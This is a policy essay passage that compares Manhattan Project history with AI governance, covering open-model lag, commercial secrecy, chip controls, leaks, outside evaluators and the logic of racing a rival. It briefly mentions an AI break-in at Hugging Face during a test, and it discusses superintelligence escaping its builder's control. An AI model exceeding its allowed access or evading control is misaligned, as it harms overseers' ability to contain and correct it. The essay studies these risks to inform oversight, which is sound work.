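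A company that refused to stop training would also take longer to do damage than Joliot did. His paper ended the secret on the day it appeared, but the company would first have to catch up with the leaders. One indication of how long that might take is the lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open model's score. As of 3 December 2026, the best open model was 93 days behind, and the best American open model was 177 days behind.

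Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on private ones. Open models may therefore look closer than they are on tests whose questions developers could see.

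On these figures, if the three leaders paused, it might take three to ten months before anyone could download a model as good as those the leaders had already released. It could take longer if followers depend on learning from the leaders' new models, because a pause would stop those releases. The fear of a single refusal is therefore a weak objection to a pause of a few weeks but a strong one to a voluntary pause of several years.

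### Commercial secrecy and what silence reveals

Flerov inferred an American bomb project from gaps in the journals. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes a smaller omission that also revealed information. The first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down, but officials removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

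Silence is less informative in AI because the leading companies already keep so much secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition as well as safety. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of the computing power behind only some well-known models. If the American government classified the leading companies' methods, a foreign scientist reading the journals might notice little change. A sudden silence from the Chinese companies that routinely release their models' weights would be easier to notice.

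Scher suggests that inspectors read public AI research for signs of forbidden work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with scientific literature. This could catch people who publish despite a ban, but would work badly against a company that had never published much.

Commercial secrecy also has a limit that wartime secrecy did not, because a company has to sell its product. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Ord notes that the Soviet Union then expanded its programme. An AI company reveals what is feasible whenever it releases a better model, and its rivals can then question and test that model. The company can still hide how it built the model, but a state project with no customers could also hide that such a model was feasible.

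Breit's committee withheld papers that might help an enemy, whereas a company has most reason to withhold whatever gives it a commercial advantage. It may guard a harmless trick that makes training cheaper and publish a dangerous result that has no commercial value. Commercial secrecy is therefore evidence that AI researchers can withhold results, but not that they are withholding the dangerous ones.

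### Chips compared with fissile material

By Ord's figures, research and the Los Alamos laboratory accounted for only about 8% of the American bomb budget. Most of the money went into plants for making uranium-235 and plutonium, so controls on those materials target the most expensive part of building a bomb. Advocates of chip controls hope to do the same for AI, since training a frontier model takes thousands of costly chips.

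| | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Ore found in many countries, then enrichment plants or reactors | A few specialised manufacturers |
| Signs of a secret stock | Radiation and unusual industrial plants | No radiation, though large data centres use a lot of electricity |
| Amount needed | Set by physics for a given bomb design | Falls as training methods improve |
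| After use | A bomb uses up its material | The same chips can train one model after another |
| Making a second one | Takes as much material again | Takes a copy of the weights, and chips to run it |

The best argument for controlling chips is that they must be manufactured, and building an advanced chip industry is very difficult. Ord notes that low-grade uranium ore, by contrast, is too plentiful for anyone to control in the long run.

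Gul reports, however, that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. LongCat was released in June 2026, and by the end of that month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Chinese chips may turn out to be like the poorer ore that the Soviet Union mined when it could not get the best. This is a serious problem for export controls aimed at China, but a smaller one for a treaty that China joined, because inspectors could then monitor its chip factories too.

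In most of the table's other rows, uranium is easier to control than chips. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who argued in 2024 for governing AI through computing power, acknowledged that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a model's weights. The second difference is more serious because, unlike a bomb's worth of plutonium, a model from one undetected training run can be copied any number of times. Chip controls could still restrict how many copies run at once.

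Inspectors would also have to keep lowering their limits on chips as training methods improved, whereas the nuclear agency's threshold for plutonium can stay the same. Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, was more hopeful, arguing in 2023 that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than the nuclear problems inspectors have already solved, provided that governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Early development matters because every year of delay leaves more chips to find.

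### Research done by AI systems

The history of the bomb offers evidence for and against the claim that rivals will rediscover whatever a scientist withholds. Ord writes that after the discovery of fission, Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week. Yet the Americans overlooked the fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British told them about it. Soviet physicists believed that natural uranium would not work in a reactor because they assumed that the uranium and moderator had to be evenly mixed. They corrected this mistake only in 1943, with the help of spies. None of these steps was especially hard once somebody questioned the assumption.

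AI systems that do research should make such oversights rarer. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. A company with thousands of automated researchers can recheck old assumptions that a small, busy team would leave alone.

Suppose a rival would need 12 months to find a secret training method and, during that time, must also wait four months for chips. Keeping the method secret delays the rival by eight months. If AI systems shorten the search to six months, secrecy delays the rival by only two months, and if they shorten it to four, secrecy adds no delay. The wait for chips stays the same, so automated research makes controls on chips more valuable relative to secrecy.

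But the leaders also have the best automated researchers, so they may make new discoveries faster than their followers can rediscover old ones. Each secret would then last for less time, but the overall lead would stay the same or grow. Keeping that lead depends on how well the leaders guard their models. Fuchs gave Moscow the results of research at Los Alamos, but someone who stole the weights of a model that does research could also use it to make new discoveries.

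Governments would find AI systems that do research harder to detect than human researchers, though Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists as closely.

### Leaks and the time left for safety work

Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote his study partly to help people developing AI. He mainly warns against making AI powerful first and working out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. He estimates that even if a company were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak within about two months to two years of each breakthrough. Its rivals would then be close behind, leaving almost no time for safety. He concludes that safety work has to go on alongside capabilities work.

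Wartime nuclear leaks reached Moscow after delays of roughly two months to two years. A summary of the MAUD report, the British study of a uranium bomb, was completed in July 1941 and reached Moscow through the spy John Cairncross in September. Moscow learned in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for bombs, about two years after American chemists had isolated the element.

Ord raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and that it had unusual advantages. Many of its sources were committed communists, and it was an American ally at the time, so passing it secrets could feel less like treason. He suspects that belief in open technology could lead AI researchers to leak in the same way. That is plausible, but belief in openness is probably a weaker motive than loyalty to a cause in wartime.

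A leak also has to be usable to shorten a lead. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union took until 1949 to test a bomb. It still needed uranium and reactors, and the head of its programme said captured German uranium brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The American lead was therefore much longer than the leaks alone would suggest. An AI company that already has enough chips could use a stolen method much sooner.

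Ord's conclusion is still sound, because it no longer depends on how well the Soviet Union spied. The measured gaps between AI models are already short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. Lifland thinks they would need many years. Even a year or two is longer than the lead any company seems to have, so a company cannot expect to get the time just by staying ahead.

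Amodei's argument against an early pause complicates Ord's advice to start early. He says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from such weak models, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, some safety work has to wait for capable models and then be done quickly, which makes a short lead more dangerous.

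### Strong models inside companies

Wartime secrecy in the bomb project kept outside scientists from checking a calculation on which everyone's life might have depended. In 1942 Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea, which could spread around the world. He and his colleagues soon calculated that this could not happen. They were right, but they had a strong reason to want that answer.

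Ord compares this with a later miscalculation. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists at Los Alamos assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the other form, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. They had spent longer on this calculation than on the one in 1942 and knew more about fusion. Ord suggests that the wartime project could have appointed a second team to repeat the work and a "red team" to make the best case for stopping, while still keeping its secrets.

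The same argument is probably stronger for AI. A stored bomb mostly does nothing, but a company can use a new model for its own coding and research before outsiders know it exists. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also happened during a test, so a rule that applied only at release might have come too late. A democratic government oversaw the bomb project, however badly, while an AI company answers first to its owners.

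Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators continuing access to each frontier company, much like an employee's. They would report incidents, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Banks already have government supervisors who work alongside their staff. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work.

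This resembles Ord's second team, and it lets a company keep its methods from competitors while someone else checks them. But Anthropic can choose its evaluators and could end the arrangement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A law could answer much of this objection by letting a public body appoint the evaluators. Amodei wants governments to make the other frontier companies accept evaluators.

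### The race with a stalled German programme

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb did so because they feared Germany would build one first. Otto Frisch later explained that "very probably some German scientists had had the same idea". But by 1942 the German project had stalled. Einstein regretted signing the letter to Roosevelt, and said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing".

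People who want to halt AI take this as a warning against racing an imagined rival. People who want to keep going answer that nobody could have known, and that Hitler with the only atomic bomb would have been a catastrophe. Ord also thinks the original decision to race was reasonable on the evidence available, although signs of the American work slightly sped up the German project.

The two lessons are easier to reconcile if the decision to start is kept apart from the decision to continue. Let q be the chance that the rival is really racing. Let L be the extra loss from holding back if it is, and R the extra harm from racing if it is not. Racing is the better choice when qL is greater than (1 − q)R, or

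q > R / (R + L)

If L is nine times R, a 10% chance that the rival is racing is enough to justify starting. A German monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that the scientists could sensibly start with only a small suspicion that Germany was building one. But q, the chance that the rival was racing, fell as the war went on, and the project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up on the bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed. The Americans tested their first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

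The United States and Britain also did surprisingly little to find out what q was. Ord is puzzled that they seem to have spied so little on the German project until the invasion of France in 1944. In 1943 leading American scientists began theoretical work on poisoning an enemy with radioactive material, because they feared that Germany might be preparing to do the same. They dropped the idea after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

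Better information can speed up a race as well as slow it. Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its own programme if it had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got. In general, people speed up when they learn that a rival is close and slow down when they learn that it is far behind.

AI companies know much more about each other's abilities than the physicists did, because they can test each other's released models. They know less about what governments intend or may be doing in secret. Gul writes that China is more concerned with practical uses of AI than with artificial general intelligence, which is mainly an American goal. If so, the two countries may not be in the same race, but one commentator's impression is not enough to rely on, and companies pursuing practical uses could still build something very powerful. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has explained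 his part in the race by saying it would happen without him. If every developer reasons this way, each will treat the others' work as evidence that the race is real.

The larger difference is in L. An American bomb could deter a German one because the Americans controlled it. If the first superintelligence escaped its builder's control, who built it would matter much less. L would then be close to zero, and even certainty about a Chinese programme would hardly justify racing. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime project, recognised such an exception when he heard about Teller's calculation. He recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. But if builders can control superintelligence, L could be enormous. The German case therefore can't settle the argument over racing China, because the two sides disagree mainly about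 whether anyone could control the technology.

### Arguments that do not need the analogy

One way to test how much an argument depends on nuclear history is to remove the history and see what remains.

| Argument | What supports it without nuclear history | What still rests on the nuclear case |
|---|---|---|
| A long voluntary pause would fail | The number of developers and the short gaps between their models | Little |
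| Limits on chips lose their force over time | Measured improvements in training methods | Little |
| Outsiders should check models before release | Companies' use of unreleased models, and incidents during tests | The example of experts making a large mistake in secret |
| AI secrets will leak within two years | Some reason to doubt company security | The estimate of how long it takes |
| States will agree to control chips | The small number of manufacturers | Most of the evidence that rivals can cooperate this way |
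| A shock could make a treaty possible | Almost nothing so far | Nearly all of it |

The arguments in the lower half are weaker because they generalise from a single technology. Ord acknowledges that history cannot be rerun to see what else might have happened, and recommends studying other cases, such as radar and human genome sequencing.

The last argument comes from Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 officials seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do. Some advocates of an AI treaty hope that an accident would have a similar effect. The accident would have to be frightening enough to persuade governments but small enough to leave them time to act. Cooperation between the United States and China has so far been more modest than a treaty. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps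 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would not require either country to slow down or reveal its methods.
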